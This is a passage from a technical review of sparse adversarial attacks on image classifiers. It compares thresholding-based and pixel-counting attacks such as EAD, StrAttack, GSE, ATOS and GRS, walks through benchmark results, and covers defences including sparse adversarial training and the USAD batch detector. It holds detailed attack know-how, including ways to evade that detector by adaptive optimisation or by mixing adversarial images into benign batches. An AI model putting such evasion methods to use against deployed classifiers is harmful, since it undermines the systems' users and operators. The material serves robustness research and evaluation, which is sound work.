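In Kanzow and Weiß's MNIST experiment, described earlier, hard thresholding changed about 17 pixels on average, while their penalty method changed about 11 with spectral gradient steps and about 29 with proximal steps. The experiment holds more fixed than most comparisons of attacks. All three solvers used the same images, network and loss, and the weight on the ℓ0 size started at 10 and fell by 10% at a time.

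The proximal version has its own thresholding rule. Each change v has a partner y, which determines the pixel's ℓ1 weight, and the proximal step adjusts both together. Let r be the step size times the penalty on the product |v|y. If y is positive and r is below 1, the new change is

0 if |v| ≤ ry,  
(|v| − ry)/(1 − r²), with the sign of v, if ry < |v| < y/r,  
v if |v| ≥ y/r.

With r = 0.5 and y = 0.3, changes below 0.15 become zero, a change of 0.4 becomes 0.33, and changes above 0.6 stay as they are. This rule has no jump and does not shrink large changes. Once r reaches 1, the middle range disappears and the rule becomes hard thresholding with a cut-off of y. Kanzow and Weiß raise the penalty during the search, which moves the rule toward hard thresholding.

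This version changed the most pixels, even though its rule avoids both shrinkage and jumps. The spectral version minimises the same objective but takes Barzilai–Borwein steps and projects onto a set of constraints instead of thresholding. The gap between 11 and 29 pixels therefore comes from the solver, not the penalty.

The ranking also depends on the problem. Kanzow and Weiß ran a second test on dictionary learning, which reconstructs data from a few entries in a learned set of patterns. The proximal version reached the best objective in about 90 of 100 problems and the spectral version in about 10, while hard and soft thresholding never did. In the MNIST experiment, hard thresholding was by far the fastest of the three solvers tested. That experiment did not include soft thresholding, so its results cannot establish whether hard thresholding changes fewer pixels than soft thresholding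 in an attack.

### Thresholding whole patches

StrAttack, an early group-sparse attack, applies group soft thresholding to square patches. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, penalise the sum of the patches' Euclidean lengths as well as the squared ℓ2 size, and limit how much any value may change. This combination has no simple proximal operator, because clipping one value affects how much the rest of its patch should shrink. They therefore use ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits the problem among four copies of the perturbation:

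1. The first copy is scaled down to reduce the ℓ2 size.
2. The second is clipped to the allowed range.
3. The third goes through group soft thresholding.
4. The fourth takes a gradient step on the attack loss, with extra terms that pull it towards the other three.

After each round, the attack updates a set of multipliers to bring the copies closer together. At the end, it can set small changes to zero and optimise the remaining ones again without the group penalty, which undoes their shrinkage.

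On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images and nine targets each, StrAttack changed 487 values on average and the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 2,956. The perturbations had almost the same Euclidean length, 0.353 for StrAttack and 0.347 for Carlini–Wagner. When the smallest changes were deleted from the Carlini–Wagner perturbations until they were as sparse as StrAttack's, only 6.7% still succeeded, so applying a cut-off after a dense attack does not work as well as StrAttack. Letting the patches overlap raised StrAttack's count to 562, because at least two groups then control each shared region.

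These results show that group thresholding works, but not that it beats soft thresholding, because the baseline, the Carlini–Wagner attack, has no sparsity penalty. Xu and colleagues note that their formulation includes EAD's objective as a special case, but they leave EAD out of their main comparison.

Sadiku and colleagues say that the ℓ1/2 rule alone can produce very sparse perturbations, but with large, easily visible changes that may miss the most important pixels. Their attack, GSE, therefore works in two phases and uses the rule only to select pixels.

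In the first phase, every pixel has its own penalty weight. Each iteration takes a gradient step, applies the ℓ1/2 rule, adds momentum and then updates the weights:

1. Mark the pixels that have changed, and blur this map so that the marks spread to their neighbours.
2. For each pixel that the blurred marks reach, divide the weight by 1 plus the blurred value. This makes the pixel easier to change.
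3. For all other pixels, divide the weight by a constant q of at most 1, which raises it or leaves it the same.

In the second phase, GSE keeps only the pixels whose weight has fallen below its starting value. It drops the ℓ1/2 penalty and uses accelerated gradient descent over those pixels to minimise the attack loss plus a multiple of the perturbation's Euclidean length. The changes to those pixels can then grow or shrink without affecting which pixels are selected.

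*Group-wise Sparse and Explainable Adversarial Attacks* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives q = 0.25 and 30 selection iterations for CIFAR-10. The weight of a pixel far from any change therefore quadruples in each iteration, and after a few iterations the pixel has almost no chance of being selected. For ImageNet-sized images q is 0.9, so the weight rises by only 11% each time.

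Both attacks succeeded on every image in the following tests. The counts are average numbers of changed pixels:

| Network | GSE, untargeted | StrAttack, untargeted | GSE, targeted | StrAttack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 41.7 | 118 | 86.3 | 231 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 1,629 | 7,265 | 12,014 | 15,071 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 941 | 3,589 | 2,667 | 8,729 |

GSE changes fewer pixels than StrAttack in every comparison, but the margin varies widely. On the ResNet50, it changes 78% fewer in untargeted attacks and 20% fewer in targeted ones. On a ResNet50 trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, GSE changed 14,246 pixels, 12% fewer than StrAttack's 16,163, and GSE failed on 1.5% of the images.

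A smaller test on 100 CIFAR-10 images included SAPF and the group version of the homotopy attack. In untargeted attacks, GSE changed 42.5 pixels, the homotopy attack 55.3 and SAPF 87.3. In targeted attacks, the counts were nearly equal, at 107, 113 and 109 respectively. GSE's main advantage there was speed, as it took about 4 seconds per image, compared with 277 for SAPF and 754 for the homotopy attack. GSE's perturbations had the largest Euclidean length in both settings.

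Every attack ran for 200 iterations, but the tuning was uneven. Sadiku and colleagues searched for the GSE settings that minimised the number of changed pixels plus the number of separate clusters while keeping the success rate at 100%. They used the published settings for StrAttack and the homotopy attack, and tuned only SAPF's sparsity weight to reduce the number of changed pixels. They also did not test GSE with soft thresholding in the first phase, so it is hard to tell how much the ℓ1/2 rule itself contributes to GSE's results. The second phase removes the shrinkage in either case, so it might improve a selection made by soft thresholding just as much.

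### Smooth counts instead of thresholds

ATOS, the attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replaces thresholding with a smooth approximation of the count. Each group of values contributes

1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂²/(2σ²)),

where a group can be a single value, a pixel or one of many overlapping patches. With σ = 0.05 and one value per group, a change of 0.3 counts as 1 and a change of 0.03 as 0.16. With σ = 0.01, the smaller change counts as 0.99.

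The attack starts with a σ large enough to make the penalty convex, then usually halves it after every 200 gradient steps. The penalty's maximum curvature grows as 1/σ², so the safe step size would shrink fourfold at every stage. ATOS avoids this by multiplying the penalty by σ². For a single value, the pull towards zero is then proportional to

δ · exp(−δ²/(2σ²)).

Near zero, this pull matches that of a squared penalty and weakens as δ shrinks. It vanishes once δ is several times σ, so large changes keep their size, as they do under hard thresholding. Values don't jump to or from zero, and the early convex stages may help the search avoid some poor local minima.

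The approximation still does not produce exact zeros, so ATOS rounds the perturbation to whole grey levels after the search. This cut-off removes any change smaller than half a level, or about 0.002. If the rounded image no longer has the wanted label, the attack increases the weight on its loss and starts again. σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, applies its cut-off in every iteration instead.

ATOS's closest rival among thresholding attacks is GSA-SCAD, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. It uses proximal steps with the SCAD penalty, which behaves like ℓ1 for small changes and levels off for large ones. The average numbers of changed values, with both attacks working on single values, were:

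| Network | GSA-SCAD, any wrong label | ATOS, any wrong label | GSA-SCAD, least likely label | ATOS, least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 21 | 14 | 51 | 35 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 548 | 141 | 1,532 | 691 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 165 | 371 | 631 | 899 |

ATOS changes far fewer values than GSA-SCAD on the ResNet152, but more than twice as many on the transformer when any wrong label counts as success. When ATOS and GSE both concentrate their changes in compact regions, ATOS changes fewer pixels in three of six tests and GSE changes fewer in the other three, although GSE fails on 0.3% to 1.6% of the images in five of the six.

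The attacks were tuned more evenly than in the GSE experiments, because each one got a grid search over its settings and was given looser settings for images on which it failed. Even so, results for the same attack vary widely between papers. In Sadiku and colleagues' untargeted CIFAR-10 test, the group version of the homotopy attack succeeded on every image and changed 55 pixels on average. In the ATOS experiments, which used a different CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 63% of the images and changed 309. That gap is larger than most differences between thresholding rules within either paper.

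## How does soft thresholding compare with other sparse attacks?

Most of the attacks that find the smallest ℓ1 perturbations use soft thresholding, but so do some of the weakest attacks. Most attacks that try to change as few pixels as possible use other methods, and the size of the gradient is a less reliable guide for them.

### EAD's original results

In 2017, Chen and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet images on the Inception-v3 network, with nine target labels for each image. The successful perturbations had these average sizes:

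| | Success | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, ℓ1 rule | 100% | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 232.2 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Iterated gradient method, ℓ1 version | 77% | 526.4 | 1.61 | 0.05 |

EAD's perturbations are 82% smaller than the Carlini–Wagner attack's in ℓ1 norm. But the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises Euclidean length, and by that measure its perturbations are less than half the size of EAD's.

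The comparison included only two other ℓ1 attacks, both weak gradient methods. The single-step method succeeded in only 1% of the ImageNet attacks. The iterated method's ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions divide the gradient by its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms respectively, so both step in the same direction and change every value whose gradient isn't zero. Neither version therefore favours sparse perturbations. Each run also had only ten steps. The results show that EAD finds much smaller ℓ1 perturbations than the attacks available in 2017, but not how close it comes to the smallest possible ones.

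### A common test

AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from six libraries and the original code. It runs each implementation on the whole CIFAR-10 test set against five networks, and runs the better ones on 5,000 ImageNet images against four networks as well. All attacks are untargeted and use their default settings, with a few adjustments to fit the limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark gives it correct predictions and zero gradients, so the code keeps running but makes no more progress.

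The benchmark's score is the optimality measure from the section on stopping. For each correctly classified image, let d be the smallest successful perturbation from the attack in question and d* the smallest from any attack. Let ε₀ be the largest d* among these images. Cinà and colleagues define the score through areas under accuracy curves, which amounts to

score = 100 · (sum of max(ε₀ − d, 0)) / (sum of (ε₀ − d*)).

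Suppose the best known sizes for three images are 1, 2 and 3, and an attack finds 2, 2 and 4. Then ε₀ is 3, the upper sum is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, the lower sum is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, and the score is 67.

Small differences between high scores can correspond to large differences in perturbation size, so a score of 90 doesn't mean that the perturbations are 10% too large. If the hardest image needs an ℓ1 size of 30 and a typical one needs 3, an attack that finds a perturbation of size 6 on the typical image, twice what is needed, still gets 24/27, or 89%, of the available credit there.

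The average ℓ1 scores include:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 93.2 | 97.3 |
| ℓ1-APGD (Croce and Hein's adaptive ℓ1 attack) | 90.9 | 98.0 |
| EAD, Foolbox | 72 | 90.7 |
| EAD, ART | 53.3 | not listed |

The benchmark's summary table gives Foolbox's EAD a score of 70 on CIFAR-10, but that row seems to contain the results of another attack. It lists 923 forward and 923 backward passes, the averages for ALMA, an attack based on augmented Lagrangians. EAD averaged 385 forward and 197 backward passes. Its scores on the five networks average 72, but it ranks fifth with either score.

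### One operator, very different scores

PDPGD, ℓ1-APGD and both versions of EAD all use soft thresholding, but their scores range from 53 to 93. The soft-thresholding step solves its subproblem exactly in all of them, so the differences must come from the loss, the step size, how the attack sets the threshold and how many passes it uses to set it.

The limit on passes probably accounts for much of EAD's deficit. Its original settings use nine runs of 1,000 iterations, or about 18,000 passes, while PDPGD adjusts its penalty weight within a single run. When Matyasko and Chau gave EAD 90,000 iterations per image on CIFAR-10, its perturbations were only 4% to 8% larger than PDPGD's. On ImageNet, Foolbox's EAD scored 90.7 with 609 passes, while PDPGD scored 97.3 with 1,998, so EAD may still be a sensible choice for a quick test.

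EAD's gradient step could also be part of the problem. Unlike most of the top-ranked attacks, EAD doesn't normalise the gradient, so its fixed starting step can suit one network but not another. Foolbox's version of EAD trails PDPGD by only 7 points on the network with gradient obfuscation, but by 45 points on the one with adversarial training for unseen attacks. The benchmark doesn't test whether normalising EAD's gradient would close that gap.

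Implementation matters about as much as the choice of attack. The two versions of EAD are 19 points apart on CIFAR-10, and ART's version scores below Foolbox's ordinary projected gradient descent with an ℓ1 budget (55.6). A claim that a new attack beats EAD therefore means little without the name of the implementation and its settings.

The ranking compares ℓ1 attacks by the ℓ1 size of their perturbations rather than by the number of pixels they change, and it omits StrAttack, the homotopy attack and GSE.

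### Soft thresholding with a budget

ℓ1-APGD has no penalty weight. It belongs to a group of attacks that fix an ℓ1 budget B, take a gradient step to a point v, and then move to the nearest perturbation within the budget:

minimise ½‖δ − v‖₂², subject to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ B.

This projection is also soft thresholding. If v exceeds the budget, put a price θ on each unit of ℓ1 size and minimise

½‖δ − v‖₂² + θ(‖δ‖₁ − B).

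The term θB is constant, so it doesn't affect the solution. Without it, the problem is the one a penalised attack solves at each iteration, with θ in place of αλ, so the solution is soft thresholding with threshold θ.

The only remaining task is to find θ. As θ rises from zero to the largest absolute value in v, the ℓ1 size of the result falls continuously from ‖v‖₁ to zero, so exactly one θ gives B. Bisection finds it without further passes through the network. For example, if v = (0.5, 0.3, −0.08, 0.05), which has an ℓ1 size of 0.93, and B = 0.6, then θ = 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0), whose ℓ1 size is 0.6.

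Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, show that when pixel values are limited, the exact solution is still to shrink and then clip, but θ must be chosen so that the clipped result meets the budget. If the first value in the example can rise by only 0.3, a threshold of 0.1 followed by clipping uses only 0.5 of the 0.6 budget. The correct threshold is 0.043, which gives about (0.3, 0.257, −0.037, 0.007). All four values now change, because the limit on the first leaves more of the budget for the others.

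A penalised attack fixes the threshold and accepts whatever ℓ1 size results, while a budgeted attack fixes the ℓ1 budget and adjusts the threshold to meet it. When a budgeted attack converges with threshold θ and step size α, the loss gradient has magnitude θ/α at every changed value that is not at its limit, and at most θ/α at every unchanged value. These are the conditions for a penalised solution with penalty weight λ = θ/α, so the budget determines the penalty weight.

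The four-pixel example from earlier sections shows how the two searches differ. With slopes of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, a starting margin of 0.98, α = 0.01 and a budget of 0.25, the first three iterations change all four pixels and stay within the budget, and shrinkage begins at the fourth. The change to pixel 4 returns to zero at iteration 5 and the change to pixel 3 at iteration 7. The label flips at iteration 12, with pixel 1 changed by 0.245 and pixel 2 by 0.005. In the last five iterations the threshold is 0.03, which corresponds to a penalty weight of 3. The perturbation starts dense and becomes sparse because the pixels share a limited budget. A fixed penalty of 3 would have left pixels 2 to 4 unchanged throughout.

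The attacker now has to choose B instead of λ. In this example, any budget below 0.245 fails, and a large one leaves the perturbation dense because shrinkage never starts. AttackBench therefore runs ℓ1-APGD inside a search that doubles or halves the budget until it has one success and one failure, then bisects, for ten runs in all. Pintor and colleagues' FMN, which moves along the decision boundary, instead adjusts the budget after every iteration. It averages about 90 on CIFAR-10, close to ℓ1-APGD. Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE uses only the largest 1% of the slopes in each gradient step before projecting.

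### Attacks that count pixels

σ-zero, which replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation, is the highest-ranked ℓ0 attack in AttackBench. Its cut-off for deleting small changes rises while the attack succeeds and falls while it fails, much as PDPGD adjusts its penalty weight. σ-zero scores 98.4 on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 on ImageNet.

PDPGD leads the ℓ1 ranking on CIFAR-10 but scores only 39.3 and 53.6 when it minimises ℓ0, which it does by replacing soft thresholding with a different proximal operator. Likely causes include the problems described in the previous section, such as cut-offs that depend on the step size and large changes that vanish all at once. Adjusting the weight during the run is evidently not enough to overcome them.

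σ-zero's scores are less impressive than they look, because the benchmark tested only six ℓ0 implementations, compared with 21 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10. A score near 100 means that σ-zero found most of the best results in a small field. That field didn't include Sparse-PGD, the attack by Zhong and Liu, or Sparse-RS, a random search that needs no gradients.

Sparse-PGD changes a fixed number of pixels, k, and can give each one any colour. It replaces the yes-or-no choice of each pixel with a continuous score. Gradient steps update the scores and the colours in turn, and the attack draws a new set of pixels when progress stalls. Sparse-RS instead swaps randomly chosen pixels, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps a swap only if it lowers the loss. Evaluators often combine two variants of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack, which succeeds on an image if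 any of the three attacks does.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) explains why Sparse-PGD sometimes fails badly. Let g be the gradient of the margin for one pixel's three colour values and v the change to that pixel. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L as the pixel changes, the predicted effect g · v is wrong by at most

(L/2)‖v‖₂².

Each colour value can change by up to 1, so ‖v‖₂² can be as large as 3 and the error as large as 1.5L. An attack that moves each value by 0.01 has an error of at most 0.00015L. This bound is 10,000 times smaller than for a full change, while the predicted effect is only 100 times smaller. A gradient accurate enough for small steps can therefore be too inaccurate for choosing which pixels to replace outright.

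Measurements during a search support this. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet it was between −0.21 and 0.04. On two of the ImageNet networks, the linear approximation predicted that the top 0.1% of candidate pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The approximation was worst for the pixels with the largest gradients.

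The gradient was more reliable for choosing a pixel's colour and for predicting which pixels an attack could restore to their original values. The gradient's signs in a pixel's three colour channels pick one of eight extreme colours, and on the robust CIFAR-10 networks this was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. On the robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between the predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring a changed pixel, but only 0.06 to 0.12 for changing a new one.

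The paper's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), applies these findings:

1. Start with k random pixels in random colours.
2. Choose some of these pixels to remove, strongly favouring those that seem to contribute least.
3. Choose the same number of new pixels, with a mild preference for those with a large predicted effect, and set their colours from the signs of the slopes.
4. Compute the actual loss and keep the swap only if the loss has fallen.
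5. Do not propose the same pixels again until a swap succeeds, unless too few others remain.

The strength of each preference depends on a temperature T. A pixel whose predicted benefit is z standard deviations above average gets a weight proportional to e^(z/T). T is 4 for additions, so a pixel four standard deviations above average is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. T is 1 for removals, which would make the same pixel 55 times as likely to be chosen.

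The next table gives the percentage of images that a network still classifies correctly after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column uses the better of its two variants.

| Network | k | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | σ-zero | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 23.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 26.9 | 6.4 |
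| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 | 26.4 |

Across 18 main settings, GRS is significantly stronger than the ensemble in 8, level with it in 9 and weaker in one (the second row above). It uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while the ensemble uses up to 70,000. Checking the loss before accepting a swap is by far the most important part of GRS. Without this check, GRS leaves 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images correctly classified.

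σ-zero's poor results here don't contradict its high score in AttackBench. It looks for the smallest perturbation instead of making the best use of a fixed number of pixels, and in its own CIFAR-10 experiments it counted colour values separately. An attack that spreads 20 changed values over 20 pixels wastes two-thirds of what a 20-pixel budget allows.

The paper also criticises EAD and ℓ1-APGD for relying on the gradient to predict the effect of full pixel changes. This criticism applies only partly to EAD, which changes a pixel over many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so it doesn't use a single gradient to predict the effect of the full change. EAD can still miss a pixel that helps only after a large change, because the perturbation of that pixel may stay at zero. The experiments include neither attack, so they don't show how often this happens.

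### How sparse are ℓ1 attacks in practice?

A perturbation can have a small ℓ1 norm and still be dense, as the first section showed. Two studies from 2026 measured the perturbations that ℓ1 attacks produce.

Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single value while keeping the ℓ1 budget the same. They tested ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN on six ordinarily trained networks, for 18 combinations. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's successes. This cap was at most 32/255 and sometimes as low as 2/255. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their successes, and the largest change to a single value fell by a median of 80%.

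The 97% largely results from the selection rule, which rejects any cap that keeps less than 95%. The caps are more informative. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 89% of the images without a cap and on 85% with a cap of 4/255. Using the full ℓ1 budget of 20 under that cap requires changing at least 1,275 values.

The study measures how spread out a perturbation is by its effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂². This equals n for n equal changes, and 1.96 for the perturbation of 0.3 and −0.4 in the first section. On the ResNet-50, Shirian and colleagues compared capped ℓ1-APGD perturbations with uncapped ones of the same ℓ1 size. The median effective support was 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it. The attack therefore tends to concentrate its changes but can usually succeed without doing so, so success within an ℓ1 budget is weak evidence that a network is vulnerable to changes in only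 a few pixels.

The attack must apply the cap during the search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished FMN perturbations to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, only 3.8% succeeded, compared with 91.9% when FMN worked within the cap from the start. Clipping afterwards shrinks the large changes when the attack can no longer compensate for them elsewhere.

Some of the uncapped searches were poor, so the results understate how much the caps limit the attacks. On an ImageNet transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that meets the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often without the cap. In a similar case on the ResNet-50, the capped attack's lead fell from 4 points to 2 when the number of runs increased from one to five.

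In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied the norm instead. The ℓp size of a perturbation δ is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ. They attacked nine network architectures on four datasets at values of p between 1 and 2, and chose each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its original value. One of their sparsity measures is the Gini index, which is zero if all changes have the same size and close to one if a single value accounts for nearly all of the change.

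Both of their measures have a peak near p = 1.3, and sparsity does not rise steadily as p approaches 1. Part of the reason is that they had to use two algorithms. At p = 1 they ran ℓ1-APGD, and from p = 1.01 upwards they ran Auto-Frank-Wolfe. The two norms are almost the same, but ℓ1-APGD changed more pixels on most networks. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order for the Gini-type measures, but the rest of the analysis agrees that ℓ1-APGD is less sparse.)

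In each iteration, Auto-Frank-Wolfe finds the perturbation within the budget that would most reduce a linear approximation of the loss, and moves part of the way towards it instead of projecting. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the best change to a value with slope w is proportional to |w| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 1.01 the exponent is 100, so a value whose slope is 5% below the steepest changes only 0.6% as much as the value with the steepest slope. Soft thresholding is much less selective in a single step, because it subtracts the same amount from every value. This difference could explain the result, although Duhme and colleagues don't test it.

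They also find that attacks with p near 1 change almost the whole image on some adversarially trained transformers. The attack needs a larger budget to lower these networks' accuracy as far as the others', and with a larger budget there is less reason to concentrate the changes in a few pixels. A paper that calls its attack sparse because it uses an ℓ1 norm should therefore also report how many pixels the attack changes.

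### Defences

Early defences did little against EAD. Chen and colleagues used it to break distilled networks, and they also retrained an MNIST network on 9,000 adversarial examples made with EAD. EAD still succeeded every time against the retrained network, although the average ℓ1 size of its perturbations rose from 14.1 to 17.0. They had made all the examples in advance, so the network never trained on attacks against its own updated weights.

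Training against dense attacks was a more serious defence. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested EAD on an MNIST network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When EAD was allowed to exceed 0.3 at individual pixels, its examples transferred to this network, which had not trained on such concentrated changes, and still had little visible distortion.

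Newer results show that training against ℓ∞ attacks gives partial protection, depending on the size of the attack. At the ℓ1 budget of 4 that Shirian and colleagues used, an XCiT transformer trained this way on CIFAR-10 withstood ℓ1-APGD on 71.5% of the images it classified correctly. The figure was about 4% for ordinarily trained networks and about 91% for a network trained against ℓ1 attacks. But GRS reduced the accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained XCiT network to 8.5% by changing 20 pixels. Changes to 20 pixels can have an ℓ1 size of up to 60, so this test allows a far larger attack.

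Concentrated changes also matter more on ℓ∞-trained networks. On the ℓ∞-trained XCiT networks for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD kept less than 95% of its successes under every cap Shirian and colleagues tried. This fits the networks' training, since a tight cap limits the attack to the small changes they were trained to resist.

Sparse adversarial training uses Sparse-PGD to generate attacks throughout training. The results depend heavily on the attack used for the evaluation. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested two CIFAR-10 networks that had trained on 120-pixel attacks, using only 20 pixels. The figures are again the percentages of images still classified correctly:

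| Training | Sparse-PGD | σ-zero | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse training | 75.0 | 78.4 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| Sparse training with the TRADES loss | 80.5 | 85.8 | 61.4 | 58.0 |

An evaluation that used only Sparse-PGD would overestimate the first network's accuracy by 40 points and the second's by 22. On these networks the gradient ranks candidate pixels in the wrong order, so an attack that follows it closely does worse than one that ignores it. Soft-thresholding attacks also depend on gradients and might fail in the same way. Anyone who uses EAD or PDPGD to test a network trained against sparse attacks should also run a gradient-free attack such as Sparse-RS.

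Another approach is to detect attacks instead of resisting them. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones, using the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the scores. One statistic compares how widely the features of the two sets are spread. A second compares how the features change when random noise is added to each image. A permutation test then repeatedly shuffles images between the two sets at random to find how large a difference chance alone would produce, which keeps false alarms at about 5%.

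Zhou and colleagues test USAD mainly against dense attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With ten CIFAR-10 images per batch, all altered by up to 4/255 per value, USAD detected every batch, while the best earlier method of its kind in the comparison detected 75%. When the attacker knew the detector and lowered its statistic along with the attack loss, USAD still detected 82% of batches of ten and nearly all batches of twenty. They also test Sparse-PGD and ℓ1 attacks, but the adaptive attack limits the largest change, not the ℓ1 size. A soft-thresholding attack could use the same strategy by adding the detector's statistic to the smooth part of its objective and leaving the shrinkage step unchanged.

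The detector also flags whole batches rather than individual images, so an attacker can make detection harder by mixing adversarial images with ordinary users' images. When 10 of the 50 images in a batch were adversarial, USAD detected 35% of the batches. The feature-spread statistic alone detected 78%, but it is much easier to evade. Against the adaptive attack, it detected only 19% of batches of ten.
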